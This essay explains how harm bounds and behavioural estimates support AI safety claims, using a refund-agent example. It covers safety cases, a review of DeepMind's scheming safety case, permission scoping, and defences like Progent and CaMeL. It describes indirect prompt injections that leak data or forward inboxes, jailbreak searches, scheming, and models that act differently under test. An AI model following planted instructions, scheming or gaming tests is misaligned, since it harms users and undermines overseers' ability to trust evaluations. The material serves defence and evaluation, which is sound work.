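# Bounding the harm an AI system could do and estimating what it tends to do

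## The two kinds of evidence

Evidence that an AI system is safe enough to deploy is mainly about either the most harm the system could do or what it is likely to do. Suppose an online shop wants an AI system to pay refunds. The shop's payment provider could cap the amount the system can move at $5,000 a day. Alternatively, the shop could run the system on 10,000 test refunds and find that it never sends money wrongly. The cap covers everything the system might do, including things nobody has thought of, but only as long as the cap works. The test results don't depend on a cap, but they cover only behaviour like that seen in the tests.

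The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse, and mistaking either for the other can be costly. If a shop relies on a clean test record instead of a cap, nothing limits its losses when a fraudster finds a new trick. A $5,000 daily cap does limit losses, but it doesn't show that the system works well, and the shop could still lose $5,000 every day, or about $1.8 million in a year, without the system ever exceeding the cap.

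### Models, agents and tool calls

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text. Most current models learned to do this from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, so that people can use them.

A model on its own can only produce output. When an AI system issues a refund, ordinary software around the model reads that output, finds a request to pay a customer $40, and passes the request to the payment provider. The request is a tool call, and engineers call the software a scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes a scaffold that gathers information from several sources, converts it into a form the model can process,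 and executes the commands in the model's output. The results become new input, and the cycle repeats. An agent is a system that pursues a goal in this way with little or no human oversight.

This arrangement matters for safety because every payment the refund agent makes has to pass through a tool call, which gives the shop a place to put a check. (The agent also sends messages to customers and staff, and a check on payments does nothing about those.)

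An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model or system, before or after deployment. In the simplest case, an evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the results.

### Capability, tendency and access

A cashier knows how to void a sale after the customer has left, which is a capability. She usually waives the receipt for regular customers, which is a tendency. She has the key to the till but not to the safe, which is a matter of access.

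For an AI system, a capability is what the model can do when it tries, or when somebody makes it try, with good tools and prompting. A tendency, called "propensity" in the technical literature, is how often the model behaves in a given way under given conditions. Access is the set of tools, data, credentials and channels that the deployed system can reach. Regulators use a somewhat wider term, "affordances". The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025), which AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. Its affordances include the level of human oversight as well as access to tools.

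An AI system may be able to do something that it tends not to do. In an example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a model may know how to explain the making of a biological weapon and still refuse to do so. The same gap can appear in ordinary work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group when it hands out responsibilities, so it regularly fails to produce the best allocation even though it could.

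More capability normally means better performance, whereas a tendency can do harm by being too strong or too weak. A refund agent will pay fraudsters if it believes every customer, and will turn away people with broken kettles if it believes nobody. A tendency therefore often has a range within which the system does its job, rather than a setting that is simply "safer".

The definition of tendency deliberately covers only what a system does, not why. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) cautions that ambiguous instructions or learned associations can produce what looks like a strategic choice. The shop loses the same amount from a wrong payment whatever the cause, although the cause will matter when somebody tries to fix the problem.

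An AI system generally needs capability, tendency and access together to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues set out these conditions for the extreme case in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. The systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. The same conditions apply when a shop's AI agent sends $900 to a fraudster. The agent must be able to compose a valid payment request, actually send one, and hold credentials that the payment provider accepts. If the shop withdraws the credentials and lets the agent only draft refunds for an employee to approve, the agent can no longer lose the money by itself, whatever its capabilities and tendencies.

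The word "generally" allows for exceptions. Some harm comes from too little capability, as when an agent misreads a decimal point and sends the wrong amount, which requires only the ability to send a payment. The push toward harm can also come from a person who instructs the system to do damage. And the factors are not independent. Bengio and colleagues write of settings where systems "have or can gain" access, and a model with strong hacking skills might obtain credentials that nobody gave it, so access that appears fixed may depend on capability.

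A deploying organisation has more control over some of these factors than others. The shop did not train the model, so it has little control over the model's capabilities. It can use instructions to influence the model's tendencies, but it then has to measure whether they worked. It can largely decide what the model has access to, which is why claims about the worst case usually start from limits on access.

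### The form of the two claims

A limit is an enforced restriction on a system, such as a permission, isolation from a network, or a cap on spending or computing power. A harm bound is a claim, derived from limits, that harm of a stated kind cannot exceed a stated size, whatever the model does, as long as the listed assumptions hold.

In the shop's case, the limit is that the payment provider declines any transfer that would take the day's total above $5,000. If the provider adds up the transfers correctly, and the agent has no other route to the shop's money and cannot raise the limit, then the agent cannot move more than $5,000 in a day. This conclusion doesn't depend on the model, so it would hold even if the shop switched to a worse one or a fraudster took over the conversation completely.

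By contrast, an instruction telling the agent never to pay out more than $5,000 a day works by changing what the model tends to do, so it is not a limit in this sense. It may work very well, but only observation can show how reliably.

Written out, the two claims look like this:

- Harm bound: if the assumptions hold, then for every action the system can take, harm is at most B.
- Tendency estimate: under conditions D, the rate of harm is about p.

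A bound on harm must hold for every action open to the system, including actions nobody has imagined. An estimate of what the system tends to do describes only how often a behavior occurs, and that frequency depends on the conditions as much as on the model.

Besides the test questions, those conditions include what *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls the operational context: how the testers reach the model, its configuration settings, the extra tools it has, and its budget for producing output. The paper also recommends recording the exact version of the system. If any of these changes, p may change too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raise this problem with a common kind of test, in which researchers describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. An agent in real use receives long, cluttered streams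 of information and acts through tools, so they argue that the written answers are unlikely to represent its behaviour. They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. But it seems to be up to anyone who applies p from one setting to the other to show that it still holds.

Real arguments often mix the two forms, sometimes within a single sentence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a family of arguments that combine deduction about design rules with empirical reasoning about behaviour. It includes a sample argument that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", with the added claim that training makes the system refuse forbidden requests "across tested scenarios". The first claim has the form of a harm bound, but its support is evidence of how the system tends to behave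 under test conditions, which cannot establish a claim about every possible use.

### What would refute each claim

A single case is enough to overturn a harm bound. If the agent moves $5,001 in a day, the shop did not have the protection it thought it had, even if the agent had stayed under the limit every day before. The failure may lie in one of the assumptions rather than in the conditional statement itself. Perhaps the agent found an old gift-card account that nobody had listed. But the shop needed the assumptions to be true as well, so a critic who finds that account first can defeat the bound before any money is lost.

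One wrong refund does not refute a claim about a rate. If testing puts the rate at about 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 refunds should include about 10 wrong ones. Twelve would be consistent with that rate, but 60 would be far too many. The shop could still reply that its customers had changed since the tests, so conditions D no longer held and the old estimate was never wrong. That might be correct, but anyone can say it after any failure, so an estimate is much more useful if whoever made it wrote down the conditions beforehand.

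Both claims also depend on which harms they count. A refund agent might pay the right sum to the right person but read a hundred other customers' records in the process. A score based on the payment would count this as a success. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine what an agent did at each step, because a correct outcome can conceal a harmful action. The payment cap also misses this harm, since it limits the money moved but not the loss of privacy.

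### Failed attacks and ordinary performance

When skilled people attack a system and fail, they show only that the attacks they tried do not work. This does not rule out the harm, because far more attacks are possible, and people with more skill or time might have succeeded.

Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. According to a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Yet they still found some way around the safety rules of every system they tested. A team that gave up on the newer model after an hour might well have truthfully reported that it found nothing, even though a jailbreak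 existed.

Failed attacks can support a bound by providing evidence for its assumptions. If experts spend a week trying to push a payment past the provider's cap and cannot, the shop has better reason to believe that the cap works. But the reason to expect the cap to stop an attack nobody tried is how the provider's check operates, and the experts' failure only adds confidence that it operates as described. A harm bound therefore still depends on observation, because it is deduced from facts about software, accounts and people that someone has to check.

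A bound gives no information about how well the system does its job. An agent can stay under a limit of $5,000 a day while paying every refund to the wrong customer, or paying nothing at all. The shop knows from the bound what a very bad day would cost in payments, but it still needs tests to learn what a normal day looks like.

### Safety cases

Organisations can combine such evidence in a safety case, a format used in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. For the refund agent, the objective might be to keep losses within what the shop could absorb, and the scope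 might be one version of the model with a fixed set of tools. The cap and the test results would be evidence for different arguments.

Unlike a folder of test reports, a safety case must include an argument that the evidence is sufficient, and the system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A record of 10,000 refunds handled without a problem is therefore not enough by itself. Someone also has to explain why future refunds will resemble those, and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

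Critics of safety cases say they can create false assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and note that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. An outside review of a safety case from the AI developer Google DeepMind gives the criticism some support. The company had cited "threat modelling and examples" for its premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples behind the premise. However, they could find this gap because the format had required the company to state the premise.

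### Why the question has become practical

When models only answered questions, a person usually stood between the output and any effect on the world, but that is often no longer true. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes systems that browse the internet, write and run code and work with other agents, in settings that include financial services. It notes that the potential harm from a mistaken or disobedient agent grows with the agent's access. Tasks have also become longer. By the end of 2026 the best agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they can make many tool calls between human checks.

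Both kinds of evidence have become harder to rely on. Limits have not always held or been tight enough. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in several evaluations took actions their operators had not intended, in one case against real people. Tests have become harder to interpret because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, and may behave differently in the two. This is a serious problem for a tendency estimate, because being in a test is then one of the conditions D, and no real customer will reproduce that condition.

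## Deciding what has to be shown

Nobody can judge whether a cap or a set of test results is good enough without knowing what it should prove. "The refund agent cannot pay out more than $10,000 on any day in the next 90 days" is specific enough for an engineer to check and a critic to challenge, while "The refund agent is safe" is too vague to support or refute.

### The refund agent in figures

From here on, the example is a larger shop, and its figures replace the earlier ones. Its agent handles 20,000 customer cases a day and may pay one refund of at most $200 per case. Most cases are questions about deliveries and end without a payment. Refunds go through a payment server, which is ordinary software outside the model. The server keeps a running total of the day's payments and rejects any refund that would take it above $10,000. An employee deals with rejected refunds.

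Without the daily total, an agent that paid the maximum in every case would cost the shop 20,000 × $200, or $4 million a day. The total cuts that to $10,000. Correct refunds count toward the total as well as wrong ones, so it allows 50 refunds of $200 or 250 of $40 a day.

The permission settings that came with the shop's agent may not be firm limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found almost no deterministic enforcement of users' permissions, meaning enforcement by software that applies a rule the same way every time. Five products are a small sample, but the finding is reason enough to put the cap in the server rather than rely on the agent's settings.

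### The first steps

The first step is to name the harm and choose a unit for it, such as money, records or lives. Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from risk, which combines the probability of the harm with its severity (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). For example, an AI agent's ability to send money is a hazard, and the risk depends on how often it sends money wrongly and how much it sends. Exposure of customer records needs a separate claim, measured in records.

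The developer next decides what period to cover. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this period the deployment window, and a developer who wants to extend it has to go through a new assessment. It also matters when a daily cap resets. If the shop's total resets at midnight, $10,000 can leave at 11:59 p.m. and another $10,000 two minutes later, so the cap holds for each calendar day but not for every 24 hours. Over a 90-day window, the same cap allows losses of $900,000.

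The shop then has to say which users and attackers its argument covers. Clymer and colleagues ask who might want to cause the harm, what resources they have and how motivated they are. The refund agent will meet honest customers, people who exaggerate, and organised fraudsters with hundreds of accounts. All of them can write whatever they like to the agent. The shop might assume that none of them can change the settings on the payment server, but a dishonest employee might be able to, and the shop should either address that risk or state that its argument leaves it out.

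The shop has to choose how much harm it will tolerate, because testing can't settle that. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the window as an example threshold, and recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes. Aviation also weighs likelihood against severity, using a grid with five levels of each. Some risk always remains, and in established safety practice a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. British regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

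Suppose the shop's owner can absorb a $10,000 loss on a bad day but wants wrong refunds to cost less than $1,000 a day on average. If p is the share of the 20,000 daily cases that end in a wrong refund, and each one costs the full $200, the average daily loss is 20,000 × p × $200, or $4 million × p. To keep this below $1,000, p has to be below 1 in 4,000, which means fewer than five wrong refunds a day on average.

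Finally, the argument has to support a particular decision, such as opening the agent to all customers for 90 days. Clymer and colleagues put this step first because people assessing a safety case need to know what the developer proposes to do. In practice, the answers affect one another, and a shop that cannot justify a full launch may still be able to justify a trial with 200 cases a day.

With these choices made, the shop can write down two claims:

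- Harm bound: on any calendar day in the next 90 days, the agent cannot refund more than $10,000 in total, whatever anyone writes to it, as long as the payment server works, nobody changes its settings and the agent has no other way to pay.
- Tendency estimate: over the same 90 days, with the expected mix of customers and fraudsters, the agent will pay a wrong refund in fewer than 1 in 4,000 cases.

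### Matching the evidence to the harm

The shop needs both claims because a payment is easy to limit but hard to judge. Other harms differ on both counts, and four questions help to show which kind of evidence an argument should rest on:

- Can somebody list the actions that would cause the harm?
- Is there a point where software or a person can block those actions?
- Can anyone reverse the harm afterwards?
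- How rare does the harm have to be?

A list of harmful actions can cover a whole class of actions without identifying which ones will cause harm. The shop cannot say in advance which refunds will be wrong, but every wrong refund is a payment, so it can limit payments as a class. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents that act for organisations, separates the ability to act, which comes from access to tools, from the requester's entitlement, which depends on records and policy. The payment server checks only the amount, not whether the customer is entitled to a refund, so the shop has to use tests to estimate the share of refunds that are wrong.

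*AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for agent software, covers whether actions with real-world effects wait for a person's approval, or whether some other constraint keeps a mistake from doing serious harm. It also covers whether someone can undo or compensate for those actions. Software practitioners care about this too, according to the interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). When people can reverse a harm, they can rely more on an estimate of what the system tends to do, since they can repair the errors they find. A cash transfer to a fraudster may be gone for good, but if the shop holds each refund for a day, staff have time to cancel the bad ones.

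How rare an error must be matters because tests are poor at finding very rare events. A one-in-a-million error would occur about every 50 days at this shop, but a test of 10,000 cases would have only about a 1% chance of including it. If one such error would ruin the shop, passing the test is not enough, and the shop needs a limit that holds even when the error occurs.

Harm from text is much harder to limit. A medical chatbot exists to give advice, and the same sentence about a dose may help one patient and injure another. The operator can filter the text, since all of it passes through the operator's servers, but the filter has to classify text by its meaning and will sometimes be wrong. Evidence about the filter is therefore again an estimate of how often it fails. Harm from persuasion is even harder to limit, because each message may be harmless while the whole conversation leads someone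 into a bad decision.

A daily cap works for refunds because the harm adds up dollar by dollar, but it works less well for dangerous information. Clymer and colleagues consider, for example, the threat of a terrorist who asks a chatbot for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. A cap of ten answers a day would do little against the terrorist, who may need only one.

Once a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are available to download, anyone with suitable computers can run the model. The developer can no longer monitor or block its use, keep its filters in place or recall the copies. Clymer and colleagues point out that other people can also train a released model further to bring out new capabilities. The case for release therefore has to cover what strangers might do with the model after changing it.

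| Harm | List of harmful actions | Blocking point | Reversible? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | All payments | Payment server | Sometimes | Cap, plus tested error rate |
| Bad medical advice | None that is complete | A filter or clinician who judges the text | Often not | Tested error rate |
| Persuasion | None that is complete | A filter that judges whole conversations | Hard to tell | Measured effects on people |
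| Dangerous information | Known topics only | A filter that judges the text | No | Tested refusals and filters, or lack of capability |
| Misuse of downloaded weights | None that is complete | None after release | No | Lack of capability, even after modification |

The table is a starting point, because the design of a service can change the answers. If the medical chatbot only drafts replies for a doctor to approve, the doctor can block bad ones, but the operator must then show how often tired doctors approve bad drafts.

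### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four types, and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is a baby who cannot walk, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. In a control argument, the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free and able to steal it, but is firmly committed to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security company and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. The manager stands for an AI adviser whose judgment is at least as reliable as that of human decision-makers.

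An inability argument has the form of a harm bound because it covers whatever the model might try. It is also the only one of the four arguments that still works after a developer releases the weights, provided it allows for the changes other people could make. But the bound depends on what the model cannot do, which developers have to establish through tests that draw out its full capability. Control arguments also have the form of a bound, but theirs depends on restrictions around the system.

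Trustworthiness arguments estimate what a system tends to do. Developers observe that a system behaves well in many situations and infer that it will continue to. Clymer and colleagues identify two main threats to that inference. Conditions in use may differ from those in testing, for instance because users together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did. Some inputs that cause terrible behaviour may also be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use.

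Deferring to an adviser also relies on an estimate of tendencies, in this case the adviser's. Even if the adviser says that a system cannot do harm, the reason to believe this is that the adviser tends to be right and honest.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness and eventually on deference as systems improved. Inability arguments stop working early, even for a modest system like the refund agent. The shop bought the agent to send payments, so it can hardly argue that the agent is unable to send them. The agent's cap supports a control argument, and its tests support a trustworthiness argument.

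### A safety case with an unclear purpose

Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro left the first steps incomplete. The case concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both a high level of stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

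*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the safety case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that includes a systematic search for reasons to doubt each step. They wrote their own description of the system, identified ways it could cause harm, weighed the test evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

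The reviewers could not tell what decision the case supported. Google DeepMind's summary document for the model cited the case, which suggests the case played a role in deployment, but a later company framework called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers came up with 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

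The unclear purpose affects how much weight the other criticisms deserve. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, and found no structured record of hazards, no target for reducing risk and no measurable conditions under which the case would expire. Those gaps are serious if the company relied on the case to deploy the model, but matter much less if it was publishing a research exercise. The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

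The case also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. To challenge the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, they cited two software failures. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes, but that loss is below the reviewers' own threshold. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 exceeded it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

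Some of the same researchers then tried to use the case from a customer's side. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robot manufacturer that wanted Gemini 2.5 to write code for machines that work alongside people. The company required a very low risk of injury and losses below $10 million, and its claim covered three months. Google DeepMind's case was a poor fit because it applied only inside Google, and the harm it ruled out was, on the reviewers' reading, a hundred times larger than the company's limit. It also relied on Google's oversight of the model, which a customer does not receive with the model.

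The team narrowed the proposal from general use to a coding agent for product developers, and added controls. It still could not justify deployment, so it changed the decision to whether the company should invest in more controls and evidence. This 12-week exercise with an invented company cannot show that the method leads to safer products, but it suggests that writing down the decision and the limit early can expose a mismatch before anyone relies on the wrong document. The refund shop could easily make the same mistake by relying on a model developer's assurance about billion-dollar disasters, which would not cover a $10,000 loss.

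### Have AI safety cases drifted from safety engineering?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think the problem goes beyond one document. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases without enough of the underlying practice. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. AI safety cases, they say, mostly argue at deployment that the developer looked for problems and found none. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not only because it did not crash in tests.

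Feakins and colleagues also object to the focus on catastrophe, which Clymer and colleagues define as something like billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that size, and who decides. They want developers to remove hazards where possible, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk.

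Part of this criticism is more about scope than error. Clymer and colleagues said they were concentrating on deployment decisions, and Buhl and colleagues described the methodology as early-stage. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which came out two months before the York paper, takes a different view. It argues that traditional safety cases assume clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers of modern AI discover many capabilities only after training, and an outside supplier may update a model without the deploying organisation's agreement. On this view, safety cases have to rely more on evidence about behaviour, and that evidence has to be kept up to date.

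The two positions are largely compatible. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods will work poorly on large neural networks, and an unpredictable model seems a reason to look for hazards earlier. Much of a deployed system is also quite conventional. The shop's payment server has a clear specification and known ways of failing, so traditional methods suit it well, even though they cannot predict what the model will write to a customer.

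A more basic objection is that the format encourages people to argue for the answer they want. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* (2026), a collection of expert views, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, still values the format for making researchers think clearly, but for the near term he now prefers risk reports, in which companies describe the risks they observe.

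Clymer and colleagues earlier proposed that an independent team write a "risk case" against the system, for assessors to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues answer that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Neither point shows that an opposing argument would be useless. For the refund agent, it might take only a few days for someone who did not build the system to list ways it could lose money, before the shop decides what it has to show.

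## Limiting the worst case through permissions

To find the ways the refund agent could lose money, the shop first lists everything the agent can reach: every tool it can call, every credential it or its tools hold, and every channel through which it sends or receives text. Next to each item, the shop writes the worst thing the agent could do with it if a fraudster controlled the agent's output. How likely that is doesn't matter yet, because a harm bound has to hold whatever the model does.

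| Item | Worst use | Limit outside the model | Can the shop undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Pays $200 in all 20,000 cases | Daily total of $10,000 | Only before the money leaves |
| Payment provider's key | Makes any payment the provider accepts | Key stays in the payment server | Often not |
| Payout details | Redirects refunds to a fraudster | No such tool; refunds go to the original card | Sometimes |
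| Customer records | Reads every customer's file | Lookup returns only the open case's customer | Not once a stranger has read them |
| Messages to customers | Sends private data or false promises | Address fixed by the case | No |
| Case notes | Misleads the employees who read them | Employees check the order itself | Depends on what they did |

The payment provider's key is easy to overlook. If the agent held it, the agent might pay people directly, and the server would not count those payments in its daily total.

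### Dangerous combinations

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. The refund agent has to read customer records and send messages, but without restrictions on either, it could send one customer's address to another. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) discusses the well-known "lethal trifecta": private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. It cites a report about GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in which a malicious instruction in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them.

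In a similar example of theirs, a coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open issues. But a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project the user can reach. Forty tools make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, too many to review by hand. It is easier to label each tool by whether it brings in untrusted text, exposes private data, or sends or changes something outside, and forbid any session from combining all three abilities.

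Parkinson and colleagues keep these labels on a session even after the agent gives up the permission, because an agent that has read a private file still has the contents. The refund shop can start every case with an empty memory and only that customer's record, so that no message can leak another customer's data.

### The arithmetic of the cap

The daily total cuts the shop's worst day from $4 million to $10,000. If nobody notices for three days, the loss is $30,000. (Strictly, 72 hours that begin at noon touch four calendar days, so the worst case is $40,000 unless the server counts over a rolling 24 hours.)

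The worst loss is therefore the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody stops the agent. Halving the cap or the delay halves the loss, but only a lower cap turns away honest customers. A one-day hold on refunds also reduces the loss, though a hold can't undo a message that a customer has already read. If staff discover the problem at the end of the third day, they can still cancel that day's refunds, which reduces the loss from $30,000 to $20,000.

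But if a fraudster uses up the capped total by 10 a.m., every honest customer after that has to wait for an employee.

This works only if the cap is enforced outside the model. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that a model trained to refuse forbidden actions is a poor substitute because, even if it refuses 99% of the time, attackers can search for inputs that fall in the other 1%. Ordinary software that checks a sum against a $10,000 limit leaves no such inputs to find, provided that it works as intended.

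### From roles to tasks

These steps follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its current task needs. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formalised it in 1975. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) says that companies have mostly applied it by role rather than by task, because reissuing an employee's permissions for every task would take too much time. An accountant therefore has every permission that accountants might need. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions for it in well under a second.

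Working out the correct permissions is harder. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps, whose developers know in advance what the app does and can list the permissions it needs. An agent's permissions have to be worked out from the user's request alone. If the request is to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code, the agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. But it has now read text that a stranger may have written, and that text could influence the software that chooses the new permissions. Clearing the agent's memory between requests would be secure, but the agent would lose its earlier work.

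Noyan's evaluation, from September 2026, used an invented company with six departments. A language model generated 600 tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading a database or emailing outsiders. Noyan used 500 tasks for training and kept 100 for the test. An agent received a permission only if three layers allowed it:

- a fixed ceiling for the department;
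- a classifier, here a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs;
- rules against certain pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests.

Noyan weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions scored 31. The department ceiling alone cut this score by 27.9%, and the ceiling and classifier together cut it by 84.4%. The rules against certain pairs of permissions added no further reduction, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, the rules reduced the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

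The 84.4% overstates the system's success because the score rises when any permission is removed, including one the task needs. A system that refused every permission would score 100%. With the ceiling and classifier together, 23% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and at least 90% of granted permissions had to be necessary, averaged across permission types. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld needed permissions from only 11% of tasks but granted more permissions that tasks didn't need.

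The test also included no attacks, and Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description. A harm bound can therefore rely on the fixed ceiling and the pair rules, but not on the classifier, because we only have an estimate of how often it chooses well. For the refund agent, a classifier could withhold the refund tool in the many cases where customers only ask about deliveries. That would prevent some accidental payments, but a fraudster could still get the tool granted by asking for a refund.

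### Checking every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. The process runs as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and writes a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and the values the agent may give them. At first the policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
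2. The agent proposes a tool call. Progent compares it with the rules and blocks it unless a rule allows it. No language model takes part in this decision.
3. Alice's list turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The language model proposes a wider policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that settles questions of logic, works out whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it does, somebody has to approve it. A narrower policy takes effect at once.
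5. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the language model into proposing a rule that allows it, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse.

Security researchers call such a planted instruction an indirect prompt injection. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents remained about as useful as before on both. They ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies in the AgentDojo test, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

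The remaining attacks succeeded because the policy allowed them. On ASB, most used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Progent guarantees that permissions do not widen without approval, but not that they were narrow enough to begin with. The refund shop could require that the amount be at most $200 and that the order belong to the open case, but no such rule can verify that the customer's kettle is really broken.

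### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the parts. These parts would work as follows in the refund shop.

A first model, the planner, receives the shop's instructions and a description of the tools, but never the customer's message. It writes a short program that looks up the order, extracts the reason for the return, compares it with the shop's rules, and refunds the original card if the rules allow it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To read the message, the interpreter calls a second model that has no tools and can only return a value, such as "arrived broken". The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels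 against the shop's policies, which might forbid payouts to any account that came from a customer's message.

A customer who writes "also refund my last ten orders" cannot add a step to the program, because the planner never reads the request. But the customer can still lie about the kettle, and the lie can affect what the program does. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data may determine which branch of an existing program runs. CaMeL therefore protects against hijacking much better than against ordinary fraud.

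Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models, in systems where a coordinating agent passes work to specialised ones. Across 949 attacked tasks per model, the average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The benefit varied widely between models, since attacks without CaMeL succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn, however, that stronger attacks might work on GPT-5.5. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

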